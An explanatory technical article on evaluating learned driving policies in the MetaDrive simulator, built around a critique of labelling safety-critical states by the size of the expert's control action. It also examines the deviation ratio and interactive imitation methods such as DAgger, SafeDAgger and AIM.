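# Labelling safety-critical states in driving simulators by the size of the expert's control action, and the rarity problem in safety evaluation

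## Driving simulators, expert policies and learning by imitation

A learned driving policy is a program that turns what a car senses into steering and pedal commands. Researchers train it on data instead of writing its rules by hand. Someone has to judge whether the policy is safe before trusting it with a car, but letting it drive and watching yields little information per hour because most driving is uneventful. The road is straight, the car ahead keeps its distance, and almost any small steering correction will do. A policy can match a good driver for nearly all of a trip and still hit a car that cuts in.

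A tester needs a way to identify safety-critical moments. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) used a very simple rule that counted a moment as safety-critical if a skilled driver would brake or steer hard in it (if the size of that driver's command exceeded 0.5). They then checked how often the policy in training did something else. Judging the rule requires a few terms and some knowledge of the simulator they used.

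A driving policy runs in time steps, several per second. The *state* is everything the policy observes at one step, such as the car's speed, its position in the lane and the vehicles nearby. The *control action* is the pair of numbers the policy outputs in response, one for steering and one for throttle or brake. The policy is the mapping from states to actions, and is now usually a neural network. The *expert* is the human or program whose driving actions the researchers treat as correct, though the expert can be wrong. The *learner* is the policy they are training to imitate the expert.

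### MetaDrive

Most of this research uses simulators, where crashes hurt nobody. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) introduced the simulator *MetaDrive* because a policy that has learned to drive in one town often fails in another, and simulators at the time had too few towns to expose the problem. MetaDrive generates new maps on demand. It picks a road block at random from seven types (straight, curve, ramp, fork, roundabout, T-intersection, four-way intersection), randomizes features such as the number of lanes and the curvature, and attaches the block to a free end of the map. If the new block would cross an existing road, the generator discards it and tries another. After too many failures, it removes the previous block and continues from there.

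The simulator fills this map with traffic. These cars follow hand-written rules for cruising, changing lanes and emergency stops, and they react to the learner's car. For safety experiments, the simulator also scatters cones, crash barriers and broken-down vehicles over the road, and it adds 1 to a cumulative cost when the learner's car hits something. Li and colleagues added these obstacles to produce near-accidents, so a drive through these scenes presumably contains many more dangerous moments than an ordinary drive.

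MetaDrive trades visual realism for this variety. Its plain graphics help it run fast. Li and colleagues reported up to 300 frames a second on a standard PC, and MetaDrive's current documentation lists up to 1,500. CARLA, another simulator common in this literature, makes roughly the opposite trade, with realistic streets, light and weather but fixed maps.

With an endless supply of maps, researchers can train on one set and test on another. When Li and colleagues trained a policy on a single map, it did far worse on new maps than on that one, and the gap closed as they added training maps. But adding more synthetic maps did not help when they tested the policies on traffic scenes that Waymo, a self-driving company, had recorded on real roads. A good score in MetaDrive therefore does not by itself show that a policy would drive well on real roads.

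In the standard set-up, a state is a list of 259 numbers. According to MetaDrive's *Observation*, a page of the simulator's documentation, 240 of them typically come from simulated laser beams that sweep the surroundings out to 50 metres, each number giving the relative distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction. The other 19 describe the car itself (its steering, heading, speed and distance to the road's edges) and the route ahead, including the positions of the next checkpoints. The list contains no camera image, and a single laser sweep measures the current distances to obstacles but not how fast those distances are shrinking.

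The control action is much smaller: two numbers, a₁ and a₂, each between -1 and 1. The formulas in MetaDrive's *Action and Policy* turn them into physical quantities by simple scaling:

- front-wheel angle = (maximum steering angle) × a₁
- engine force = (maximum engine force) × a₂ when a₂ is positive, and otherwise zero
- brake force = (maximum brake force) × |a₂| when a₂ is negative, and otherwise zero

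The steering angle applies to the two front wheels, and the engine and brake forces apply to all four. For example, an action of (0.2, -0.7) turns the front wheels a fifth of the way to their left-hand limit and applies 70% of the available braking. A policy cannot press both pedals at once because one number controls them both. Reverse gear is off by default in MetaDrive's *Configuration*, so a negative a₂ brakes the vehicle rather than reversing it.

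The maximum values used in this scaling differ between vehicles, so -0.7 is a fraction of a particular car's maximum and can slow one car harder than another. The value also measures the command rather than its effect. In the source code that MetaDrive prints alongside the formulas, full throttle adds no engine force once the car is above its top speed, and a full-brake command has almost no effect on a stationary car.

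### A program as the expert

Although a person is the natural choice of expert, many studies use a trained policy, mostly for practical reasons. Experiments with people take a long time, and Cai and colleagues note that the results vary a lot between trials. A trained policy can also give its action in any state, including the thousands in which the learner is driving and nobody has called for help. A measure that compares the learner with the expert at every dangerous moment nearly requires this, because a person would have to report, many times a second for hours, how they would have steered if they had been driving.

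Cai and colleagues' expert is a PPO-Lagrangian policy. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy drives by trial and error and is adjusted in small steps toward actions that earned more reward. The Lagrangian version maximises R - λ(C - d), where R is the reward for a drive, C measures its safety violations (here, collisions), d is the highest C the designers will tolerate, and λ is a penalty weight that rises while C exceeds d.

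Cai and colleagues trained their expert for 20 million steps, and it reached its destination in 84% of test drives. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, trained an earlier expert in MetaDrive, doubling the penalty for collisions and adding further penalties for dangerous actions. It succeeded in 86% of test drives, but its average safety cost was 1.26 per drive, equivalent to more than one collision. The scenes are hard and full of obstacles, but an expert that fails about one drive in six or seven falls some way short of a standard for safe driving, and a learner that copied its mistakes exactly would score as perfect when judged against the expert.

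### Copying the expert, and drifting away from it

The simplest way to imitate is *behavioural cloning*. Researchers record the expert's drives as pairs of a state and the action the expert took in it. Then, without letting the policy drive during training, they fit it to these pairs like any other prediction model, for instance by minimising the average squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's.

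Small errors can grow when the clone drives the car. If it steers slightly too far to the right, the car ends up about ten centimetres off the expert's line. The expert was rarely there, so the clone has less data to go on, and its next action is likely to be a bit worse. That takes the car further out. Eventually two wheels are on the verge, where the expert never went, and the training data contain no example of getting back. Statisticians call this mismatch *covariate shift*, meaning that the inputs a model receives in use come from a different distribution than the inputs it learned from. In driving, the model causes the shift itself, because its actions determine what it sees next.

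*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much a clone's mistakes can compound. Suppose a drive has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the clone picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε in states from the expert's own drives. The clone's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because the clone can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, with probability about ε at each, and may then fail to recover for the rest of the drive, which can be up to T steps. If ε is 0.001 and the drive has 1,000 steps, mistakes with no lasting effect would add at most about 1 to the total penalty, while the bound allows 1,000, which is the maximum penalty at every step.

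That is a worst case, and it will not arise on a road where a car can easily recover from drifting over the edge. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T, and they saw the drift in practice. They used a human expert's laps to train a program to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. Adding more of the expert's laps did not reduce the clone's falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, their clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from well back, so the clone had no examples that began with Mario right up against an obstacle.

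A cloned policy can also appear safe while driving poorly. Peng and colleagues trained a clone in MetaDrive on 250,000 steps of their expert's driving. Its average cost was 0.13 per drive, about a tenth of the expert's, but it averaged 15 km/h and reached the destination in only 57% of drives.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

If the data lack the states that the learner reaches, the remedy is to collect them. Ross and colleagues called their version DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert drives first, and the researchers train a clone on the resulting data. Then the clone drives, and the expert labels each state the clone reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The researchers add these pairs to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat the cycle. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions itself, so that a poor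 policy does not fill the dataset with states that no later policy will reach.

On the floating track, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each, and almost never after five. The theoretical guarantee also improves, because the extra loss now grows as uTε, with T in place of T². Here ε is the error rate in states that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the guarantee is good. But u is large and the guarantee weakens in states where one wrong action leads to a crash that even the expert could not then avoid, and these are more or less the states that a safety tester is looking for.

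DAgger's gain over cloning was less clear in MetaDrive than on the kart track. With Peng and colleagues' expert, DAgger reached the destination in 66% of drives, against 57% for cloning, but each figure had a spread of 12 points across training runs, and the average cost rose from 0.13 with cloning to 0.67 with DAgger.

DAgger works better with a program as the expert than with a person. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by feel, turning the wheel, noticing what the car does, and adjusting. Under DAgger, the person's wheel is either disconnected throughout or connected only at steps chosen by a weighted random draw, and a half-trained policy drives the car whenever the wheel is disconnected. To the driver this feels like a lag in the controls, and drivers who sense a lag tend to overcorrect, which spoils the data the method needs.

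Their alternative is *human-gated* intervention, where an intervention is a period in which the expert takes control from the learner during training. The learner drives while the expert watches. When the expert judges that the car is in an unsafe state, they take the wheel, drive back to safety without interruption, and return control to the learner. Only the expert's actions during these recoveries are added to the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between, in simulation and with a real car steering around simulated obstacles. In simulation, their policy learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag was the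 cause.

The drawback is that somebody has to watch the whole time and react fast. In *robot-gated* intervention, a program running alongside the learner decides when to call the expert, who can otherwise do something else. The program usually bases this decision on uncertainty. In Ensemble-DAgger, for example, researchers train several networks on the same data, and the program calls the expert whenever the networks' proposed actions differ by more than a fixed amount. The idea is that the networks will disagree in unfamiliar states, and that these are where the learner goes wrong.

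Cai and colleagues compared the two arrangements in MetaDrive, allowing each method 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. Cloning reached the destination in 33% of test drives, Kelly and colleagues' human-gated method in 61%, and two robot-gated methods that rely on uncertainty in 60% and 58%. Choosing when the expert steps in evidently raised the success rate a lot, but the choice between these gates made little difference. However, the "human" in this comparison was the PPO-Lagrangian policy. Cai and colleagues' rule for such a stand-in is that it takes over when its action and the learner's differ by more than a tolerance. Kelly and colleagues' drivers instead took over when they thought the car was in danger, and a person would probably let many harmless differences pass.

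Uncertainty is also an imperfect signal of danger. Cai and colleagues show two moments from training when it disagreed with the expert. In one, the car in front swerved suddenly to the right, and the expert judged that the learner needed help, but the uncertainty estimate did not trigger a warning. In the other, the estimate triggered a request for the expert even though the learner was by then competent and was taking a curve correctly. Their robot-gated algorithm, AIM, tries to avoid both errors by training a separate network to predict where the learner's action will differ from the expert's.

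## Labelling a state by the size of the expert's control action

To find out whether AIM requested help at the right moments, Cai and colleagues needed to know which moments were dangerous. MetaDrive counts collisions, but that count leaves out every state in which a crash was close and the driver avoided it. So they used the expert's reaction as a stand-in for danger. By their definition, a state in MetaDrive is safety-critical if

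√(steering² + throttle²) > 0.5

where steering and throttle are the two numbers in the expert's action, and throttle is negative when the expert brakes. The quantity on the left is the *action magnitude*, the length of an arrow drawn from (0, 0) to the action (its Euclidean length, or 2-norm). Cai and colleagues gloss an action above the threshold as "a sudden brake or a sharp turn".

Suppose the learner comes round a bend and finds a broken-down car in its lane. The expert policy receives the 259 numbers that make up this state and returns the action it would take, say (0.3, -0.7), which means some left steering and a lot of brake. The magnitude of this action is √(0.09 + 0.49), or about 0.76, which is above 0.5, so the state is labelled safety-critical. The learner may be doing something quite different, and it stays in control unless an intervention is under way.

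Labelling a state this way takes very little computation, just one pass through a small network, and requires neither a forecast of where the other cars will go nor a person to watch the recording. The label doesn't depend on the learner's action, which is used only afterwards to calculate the deviation ratio, a measure of how often the learner acts differently from the expert in labelled states. But the learner does affect which states occur, because one that keeps drifting toward the edge of the road keeps producing states in which the expert would steer back hard.

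The rule also requires actions that have a size. Cai and colleagues tested AIM in MiniGrid too, a grid-world puzzle whose only actions are turning left, turning right, moving forward and opening a door. These actions can't be ranked by size, and Cai and colleagues define safety-critical states only for MetaDrive.

### A disc inside a square

The expert's action consists of two numbers, each between -1 and 1, so the possible actions form a square with sides of length 2. The actions that earn no label fill a disc of radius 0.5 at its centre. The disc has an area of about 0.785 and the square an area of 4, so the disc covers 19.6% of the square. An expert that chose its actions uniformly at random would therefore trigger the label in about 80% of states. Labels are rare only if the expert acts gently most of the time, and the rule relies on that assumption.

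Because the boundary is a circle, two moderate commands can together be enough to label a state. Steering alone has to exceed 0.5, but steering and braking together need only about 0.354 each. This makes some physical sense, because a tyre has limited grip to share between slowing the car and turning it. But in MetaDrive the two numbers are fractions of different maximums, not measures of grip. Adding their squares treats half of the steering range, half of the engine's force and half of the brakes' force as equally drastic, though no physical law makes them so.

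A few worked examples show where the rule and its gloss part ways:

| Expert's action (steering, throttle) | Situation | Magnitude | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, -0.6) | Braking hard for a car that cuts in | 0.60 | Yes |
| (0.55, 0) | Turning sharply to avoid a barrier | 0.55 | Yes |
| (0.4, 0.35) | Accelerating moderately out of a bend | 0.53 | Yes |
| (0, 0.8) | Accelerating hard on an empty road | 0.80 | Yes |
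| (0, -0.3) | Braking early and gently for a queue | 0.30 | No |
| (0, 0) | Coasting because the car ahead is slowing | 0.00 | No |

Only the top two rows match what Cai and colleagues describe. If a sudden brake means a throttle value below -0.5 and a sharp turn means steering beyond 0.5 in either direction, about 22% of the square's labelled area is neither. Most of that 22% is hard acceleration with little steering. These are shares of area, and a real expert will use some parts of the square far more than others.

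The expert probably accelerates hard often. The standard MetaDrive reward, as Li and colleagues define it, rewards the policy at each step for the distance it has just covered, plus a small bonus proportional to its speed. Over a whole route, these two terms would give a slow car about the same total as a fast one, because both add up to a multiple of the distance driven. But reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, often by about 1% per step, so a policy scores higher by covering the distance sooner. The reward also has no penalty for using the throttle. Cai and colleagues do not specify the reward for their expert, but if it resembled this one, it favoured accelerating hard whenever the road was clear, and each state where the expert did so would count as safety-critical.

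Labelling states by the size of the expert's control action would mark some states as safety-critical even though the action has no effect, such as a throttle of 0.8 when the car is already above its top speed or -0.6 when it is standing in a queue.

### Dangerous states with small actions

A missed safety-critical state is harder to notice than a needless label, and it does more harm in a safety test. An expert that anticipates hazards brakes early and gently, as good drivers do, and rarely has to brake hard. The better it anticipates, the fewer hazards the rule labels.

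If the expert responds to danger by coasting, the labels can be reversed. On a clear road the expert holds the throttle at 0.8, and the state is labelled safety-critical. When the car ahead slows and the expert releases the throttle, the state loses the label even though the danger has increased.

A deeper problem is that the rule measures the size of the right action, whereas danger depends on what a wrong action would do. When a car is driving fast between a concrete barrier and a lorry, the right action is to carry straight on, with a magnitude close to zero, but a small steering error would cause a crash. A tight turn on an empty roundabout requires the expert to steer a long way, but a learner that turns a little late has plenty of room to correct itself.

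The rule also misses dangerous states that the expert doesn't react to. If Cai and colleagues' expert hit a car in one of its failed test drives because it never reacted, the rule would not label the states leading up to the crash as safety-critical.

Speed causes trouble of its own, because the same steering command has very different effects at different speeds. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, use a standard simplified model of a car that ignores tyre slip. At a steady speed, its sideways acceleration is

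v² × tan(δ) / L

where v is the speed, δ is the angle of the front wheels and L is the distance between the axles. At four times the speed, the same wheel angle gives sixteen times the sideways acceleration.

In a car with 2.8 metres between its axles and a maximum wheel angle of 40 degrees, a steering command of 0.05 turns the wheels by 2 degrees. At 18 km/h, the formula gives a sideways acceleration of about 0.3 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice. At 72 km/h, it gives 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity, which is a violent swerve. The action magnitude is 0.05 in both cases, a tenth of the threshold. To reach 0.5 by steering alone, the expert would have to turn the wheels by 20 degrees. At 72 km/h, that would require more than five times the acceleration of gravity, far beyond what ordinary tyres can deliver. A sensible expert would therefore almost never hold enough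 steering to trigger the label on a fast road, but would easily trigger it in a hairpin at walking pace.

### How many states would get the label?

Cai and colleagues do not report what share of states their rule labelled, or results for any threshold other than 0.5. They also do not discuss positive throttle, which their formula counts in the same way as braking. Their project page does not cover these points either. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the labelled states were a small set of emergencies or a large part of ordinary driving.

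They also do not specify whether the label uses the expert's average action or one drawn at random. Policies of this kind usually produce a probability distribution over actions, and the pseudocode for AIM draws the expert's action from one. Random noise increases the average size of an action. If each of the action's two numbers had a standard deviation of 0.3, an expert whose average action was exactly (0, 0) would exceed the threshold on about a quarter of draws.

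A different MetaDrive policy gives a rough idea of what the share could be. In *ZAPS-DA*, Shamass (2026) trained a driver with soft actor-critic, another reinforcement learning algorithm. The driver reached its destination in 86% of 150 test drives. Within a drive, its steering variance averaged 0.157 and its throttle variance 0.201. The mean squared magnitude of its control actions cannot be smaller than the sum of these variances, 0.358, so the root-mean-square magnitude was at least about 0.60, which is above Cai and colleagues' threshold.

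That still does not determine how many individual states exceed 0.5, because a few very large actions can raise the average. No squared magnitude can exceed 2, so at least 6% of the states must be above the threshold. If both commands were normally distributed around zero, about half would be. Cai and colleagues' expert came from a different algorithm and may well drive more gently, but a policy can evidently be competent by MetaDrive's standards and still make large commands frequently.

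Much of this movement was jitter. A car's inertia smooths out rapid changes in its commands, so a jerky sequence and a smooth one with the same average move the car in nearly the same way, and training does little to favour the smooth one. Shamass trained a second network to imitate a smoothed version of the policy's actions. It arrived in 81% of the same test drives, and the difference from the original policy could easily be chance. The variances fell to 0.022 for steering and 0.136 for throttle. On the same assumption of normal scatter around zero, the labelled share would drop from about half to about a fifth. A tester who replaced the original policy with the smoother one as the expert would therefore appear to find far fewer dangerous moments, even though the maps and traffic settings were the same and the driving was similar.

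An extreme case is *bang-bang* control, in which a policy uses only the largest and smallest commands. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) reports competitive performance from such policies across several simulated control problems. A bang-bang expert in MetaDrive would have an action magnitude of √2, about 1.41, in every state, so the rule would label its entire drive safety-critical.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues found a less extreme result in PufferDrive, a simulator built on recorded Waymo traffic. They compared their policies' driving with limits on acceleration and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, that earlier researchers had drawn from the extremes of human driving. Policies trained with PPO and free to use any command broke those limits on well over a quarter of steps, mostly through sideways jerk. PufferDrive and its set of commands differ from MetaDrive's,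 so the figure does not apply directly to MetaDrive. But it is a reason to doubt that a large command from a trained policy indicates danger as it would from a person, who seldom brakes hard without reason.

### Repairs and their costs

Hard acceleration is the easiest false positive to remove. A tester can set positive throttle to zero before computing the magnitude, so that only steering and braking count. The actions (0, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.35) then lose their labels, while (0.4, -0.4), a swerve with braking, keeps its label at 0.57. However, the tester will miss the occasional state in which the expert accelerates to escape, for instance to get clear of a lorry merging into its lane.

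The tester can also set separate limits for braking and steering, each suited to its command, and label a state if the expert exceeds either one. Rothenhäusler and colleagues similarly use separate comfort limits for speeding up, braking and sideways acceleration, and allow harder braking than acceleration. But the tester then has to justify two numbers, and may miss states where the expert brakes and swerves at once, which is a fairly typical way of avoiding a crash. With both limits at 0.5, for example, a state where the expert's action is (0.4, -0.4) would get no label.

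Neither change deals with an expert that is generally jittery or heavy-footed. For that, the tester could set the threshold relative to the expert's usual actions and label, say, the 5% of states in which its actions are largest. Cai and colleagues use a similar relative threshold in AIM, which requests help when its predicted disagreement with the expert is among the top 5% of predictions across states the learner has visited. But the safety-critical label they use to assess AIM has a fixed threshold of 0.5.

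A quantile threshold makes the number of labels predictable, but if the tester recalculates it for every set of drives, an hour on empty roads produces as many labels as an hour in heavy traffic. Calculating it once, on a reference set of the expert's drives, avoids this. The threshold still selects the largest actions whatever their purpose, so an expert that mostly accelerates hard would fill the top 5% with acceleration. A quantile is useless for a bang-bang expert, because all its actions are equally large.

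Another option is to label a state by how much the expert's action changes from the previous step. Steady acceleration on an empty road and a long constant curve then get no label, but a sudden release of the throttle does. The main problem is jitter. Shamass's original policy changed its steering by 0.26 and its throttle by 0.16 in an average step of a tenth of a second, which makes the average combined change at least 0.30. A threshold near that value would label jitter throughout an uneventful drive, and a much higher threshold would miss moderate reactions. This method would also label very few of the steps in a long manoeuvre. A hard stop that lasts two seconds takes up 20 steps, but the command may change sharply only in the first.

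The learner is driving most of the time, so the expert's previous action was usually not carried out. The tester should therefore compare the expert's proposed actions in two consecutive states. Comparing the expert's proposal with the learner's last command would label a state safety-critical whenever the two differ, and the label would then include part of what the deviation ratio is meant to measure.

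To deal with speed, a tester can convert the commands into accelerations before measuring their size:

√((sideways acceleration / A)² + (braking deceleration / B)²) > 1

Here A and B are the largest values that the tester regards as ordinary, in m/s². This rule can label the fast swerve with a steering command of 0.05, and it no longer labels the hairpin at walking pace. But the tester has to know each car's largest wheel angle, the distance between its axles and how it responds to its brakes. The accelerations are also predictions, since the car usually carries out the learner's command instead of the expert's, whereas Rothenhäusler and colleagues could measure what their cars did. The rule also misses slow hazards. A car that creeps around a traffic cone at 10 km/h with its wheels turned by 22 degrees has a sideways acceleration of only about 1.1 m/s², though a wrong action could still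 make it hit the cone.

A tester could instead keep the rule and use a gentler expert, but a gentler expert can drive worse. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues limited their policies to the range of aggressive human driving, the share of cars that collided rose from 0.48% to 1.65% in their best version, and the share that reached their goals fell from 98.7% to 96.9%. Shamass found that smoothing the throttle over 17 steps instead of 7 raised the share of drives that ended in a crash from 15% to 39%, because the averaging removed the brief, hard braking that the policy relied on near other cars. At least some large commands prevent crashes, which is the intuition behind the rule, so an expert that no longer gives them is a poor standard for judging other drivers.

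The car between the barrier and the lorry remains unlabelled under all of these variants because the expert has no reason to do anything but drive straight ahead. To identify this state, a tester has to measure something about the surroundings, such as the gap on each side.

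## Measuring how often a learner deviates from the expert in labelled states

A label marks a state in which the expert would act forcefully, but it carries no information about what the learner would do there. To find out, Cai and colleagues measure the distance between the two actions:

f = 1 if (difference in steering)² + (difference in throttle)² > ε, and f = 0 otherwise

Here ε is a tolerance. A labelled state with f = 1 is a *deviation state*, and the *deviation ratio* is the number of deviation states divided by the number of labelled states.

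Suppose again that the learner comes upon a broken-down car and the expert would choose (0.3, -0.7). If the learner chooses (0.2, -0.6), the squared distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, which is within a tolerance of 0.1. If it chooses (0.1, 0.2) and so keeps accelerating gently, the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85, which exceeds the tolerance, so this is a deviation state.

The test ignores the direction of an error. Braking at -1 and braking at -0.4 are equally far from the expert's -0.7, although braking too hard is usually the safer mistake in front of an obstacle. A learner that passes the car on the left when the expert would pass on the right also gets a large distance, even if both sides are clear.

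### SafeDAgger's label

In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) had already used the squared distance between the learner's action and the expert's to define safety itself. Their algorithm, SafeDAgger, labels a state unsafe if this distance exceeds a threshold τ. A second network, the safety policy, learns to predict this label without consulting the expert. When it predicts "unsafe", the expert takes over, and only those states go into the new training data.

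Zhang and Cho tested it in TORCS, a racing simulator, with a hand-written program as the expert and a learner that saw only a camera image. The distance covered steering but not braking, so if the expert braked in a straight line for a stopped car and the learner drove straight into it, the state would be labelled "safe". They set τ to 0.0025, which made a state unsafe when the steering difference was more than 0.05. They chose this threshold so that roughly a fifth of the initial training examples would count as unsafe (22.3% did), and it has no physical basis.

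The label worked well as a cue for calling the expert. A cloned learner completed all its laps when the safety policy could hand the car to the expert, which drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner completed its laps without the expert's help.

SafeDAgger's label depends on the learner, so it never marks a state as unsafe for a learner that imitates the expert perfectly, even when the car is very close to a lorry. Cai and colleagues' label depends only on the expert, so a hazardous state still counts after the learner has mastered it. This makes it possible to measure the fraction of labelled states in which the learner deviates from the expert.

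### Why the ratio covers only labelled states

Suppose a learner drives for 10,000 steps, and 400 of the states get the label. The learner deviates from the expert in 60 of the labelled states and in 96 of the other 9,600. Its deviation ratio is 60/400, or 15%, but its deviation rate over the whole drive is 156/10,000, or 1.56%. A tester who saw only the second figure would know that the learner matches the expert more than 98% of the time, but not that it deviates in 15% of the states where the expert would brake or steer hard.

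More practice at ordinary driving could remove all 96 of the other deviations. The overall rate would then fall to 0.6%, but the ratio would stay at 15%.

The ratio is useful only if the label is selective. If a jittery expert triggers the label in half of all states, the ratio mostly measures ordinary driving again.

Some of the contrast between labelled states and the rest is also arithmetic. If a learner always outputs (0, 0), its squared distance from the expert is the expert's action magnitude squared, which is above 0.25 in every labelled state. With ε at 0.1, its deviation ratio in labelled states is therefore 100%, while in unlabelled states it deviates only where the expert's magnitude is above about 0.32. A learner that copies every action at half strength exceeds the same tolerance only where the expert's magnitude is above 0.63, so it never deviates in an unlabelled state.

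A learner is fairly likely to respond too weakly, because a network that minimises squared error averages over examples it cannot tell apart, and the average of a hard brake and no brake is a weak brake. So a deviation ratio far above the rate elsewhere does not prove that dangerous states are harder for the learner. It may weaken its actions by the same proportion in every state. Comparing the ratios of two learners is more reliable than comparing one learner's ratio with its own rate in other states.

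Randomness in the expert's actions can also create deviations. Suppose the expert's average action in some state is (0, 0) and the learner copies it exactly. If the tester samples the expert's action and the sample has a magnitude above 0.5, the state gets the label and the learner's squared distance from the sample is above 0.25. With ε at 0.1, each such sample produces a deviation state, though the learner could not have done better. Using the expert's average action for both the label and the comparison avoids this.

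### A tolerance that may move with the learner

Cai and colleagues compute ε as the mean squared distance between the learner's actions and the expert's, over the states in which the expert has given demonstrations. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) had earlier set a tolerance in this way to decide when a robot was ready to take back control from a person, and Cai and colleagues follow it.

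Setting ε to the mean squared distance is a sensible way to decide when to end an intervention, but it is awkward for measuring progress because ε shrinks as the learner improves. For example, if four states have squared distances of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.37, then ε is 0.1 and one state in four is a deviation. If the learner halves every error, ε falls to 0.025 and one state in four is still a deviation. If the learner instead improves only in its worst state, from 0.37 to 0.05, ε falls to 0.02 and the count is again one in four, whereas a tolerance fixed at 0.1 would give none.

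Unless all the values are equal, at least one lies above the mean. The ratio therefore almost never reaches zero on the data used to set the tolerance, however good the learner becomes. A large tolerance also helps poor learners, and once ε exceeds 0.25, even a learner that does nothing starts to pass in some labelled states.

It is unclear whether Cai and colleagues' published curve has this problem. Their formula averages over the current learner's actions, which suggests that the tolerance ε changes with the learner. But their pseudocode computes ε once, after a short warm-up, and from then on updates only the threshold for requesting help. Their definition of the deviation ratio uses f but gives no value for ε. If ε was fixed, a falling curve means that the learner came closer to the expert in labelled states. If ε changed, it means only that the errors in labelled states shrank relative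 to the average error on the expert's data.

It is also unclear whether every method was tested with the same value of ε. In their appendix, Cai and colleagues use the same threshold for returning control in all three robot-gated methods, but they cite the formula for requesting help, apparently by mistake. Even a shared formula for ε would give different values, because each method has its own learner and set of demonstrations. A tester comparing methods can avoid these problems by choosing one tolerance in advance, applying it to every method, and repeating the count at a stricter and a looser value.

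Other researchers object to any single tolerance, fixed or not. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, argue that a car in open space can safely depart much further from the expert's action than a car beside a wall. Hoque and colleagues raise the same objection for robot arms, where a difference that is harmless while the gripper moves through free space can ruin a grasp. Restricting the count to labelled states helps only if those states have similar margins for error, and the size of the expert's action does not measure that margin.

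Menda and colleagues also show that a learner can agree with the expert by chance. They trained networks to balance a pendulum and let the learner act only where its output was close to the expert's. They adjusted the tolerance so that the learner could act in a chosen share of all states. Some of those states were scattered across unfamiliar and often dangerous regions, where the learner's output happened to cross the correct value. A driving learner can likewise pass the test in a labelled state by luck and be badly wrong a tenth of a second later.

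### Each learner meets its own states

A learner's driving affects which states it meets, so two learners on the same map meet different labelled states. Suppose a cautious learner meets 100 labelled states in 10,000 steps and deviates in 20, while a rougher one meets 400 in the same number of steps and deviates in 60. The rougher learner has the better ratio, 15% against 20%, but three times as many deviations. A tester should report the count as well as the ratio. Cai and colleagues publish only the ratio, so readers cannot tell whether a method improved by handling labelled states better or by meeting a different mix of them.

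The expert's interventions during training also change the mix of states being scored. While the expert is driving, the car passes through states that an expert reaches, and a program can still compare the learner's proposed action with the expert's in each one. If the tester includes these states, a method that calls the expert more often is scored on more of them.

It is probably better to score every learner both on one recorded set of states and on its own drives. The recording gives all the learners the same denominator, but if it comes from the expert's drives, a learner that keeps drifting toward the verge will never be scored there. A learner that does well on the recording and badly on its own drives has a problem with drift.

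Long manoeuvres also count more than short ones. A learner that misses one two-second stop can add 20 deviation states, as many as if it had missed 20 separate one-step corrections.

### How AIM decides when to ask for help

Cai and colleagues introduced the ratio to test AIM (Adaptive Intervention Mechanism), which adapts an idea from PVP, a human-gated method described in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025). When a person takes over in PVP, a network learns to give the value +1 to the person's action and -1 to the learner's action that the person overrode. The learner comes to prefer actions with high values.

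AIM reverses the signs and uses the network as an alarm. Its *proxy Q-function*, Q(s, a), estimates how likely the expert would be to intervene if the learner took action a in state s. In each state where the expert has given a demonstration, training pushes Q toward -1 for the expert's action and toward +1 for the learner's action, the latter only if the two differ by more than the tolerance. The loss is

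average of (Q(s, expert's action) + 1)² + average of f × (Q(s, learner's action) - 1)²

When the learner's action is within tolerance, f is zero and the second term vanishes. Nothing in training then keeps that action's value high, and because the action is close to the expert's, its value tends to fall toward -1 too. The warning signal therefore weakens as the learner improves. An uncertainty estimate isn't tied to the expert's actions in this way, so several networks can agree in a familiar state and all be wrong.

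These labels exist only where the expert has driven. To reach other states, AIM adds a second loss, which reinforcement learning calls a *temporal-difference* loss:

average of (Q(s, a) - 0.99 × max Q(s′, a′))²

Here s′ is the state that follows s, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. If the next state has a high value, this loss raises the value of the current state too, and over many updates high values spread to earlier states in the drive. AIM can then call the expert some steps before the learner's mistake. The maximum is a slightly odd choice for deciding when to call the expert, because it picks the next action most in need of correction whether or not the learner would take it. This could raise values everywhere, but a general rise would do little harm because the threshold for a request is relative.

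AIM requests help when Q(s, learner's action) exceeds a threshold β. This threshold is the 95th percentile of Q, computed with the learner's current actions, over the states in which the learner has been driving. After a request, the expert drives until the squared distance between its action and the learner's is no more than ε. The learner trains on the expert's demonstrations by ordinary imitation, and AIM updates Q and β during training.

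Cai and colleagues write that the rate of requests falls automatically as the learner becomes proficient. Setting β at a percentile does not guarantee this, because about 5% of the recorded states lie above β however well the learner drives. Requests become rarer only if the states the learner now encounters score lower than the recorded ones. The expert's total time in control can also fall because each intervention ends sooner.

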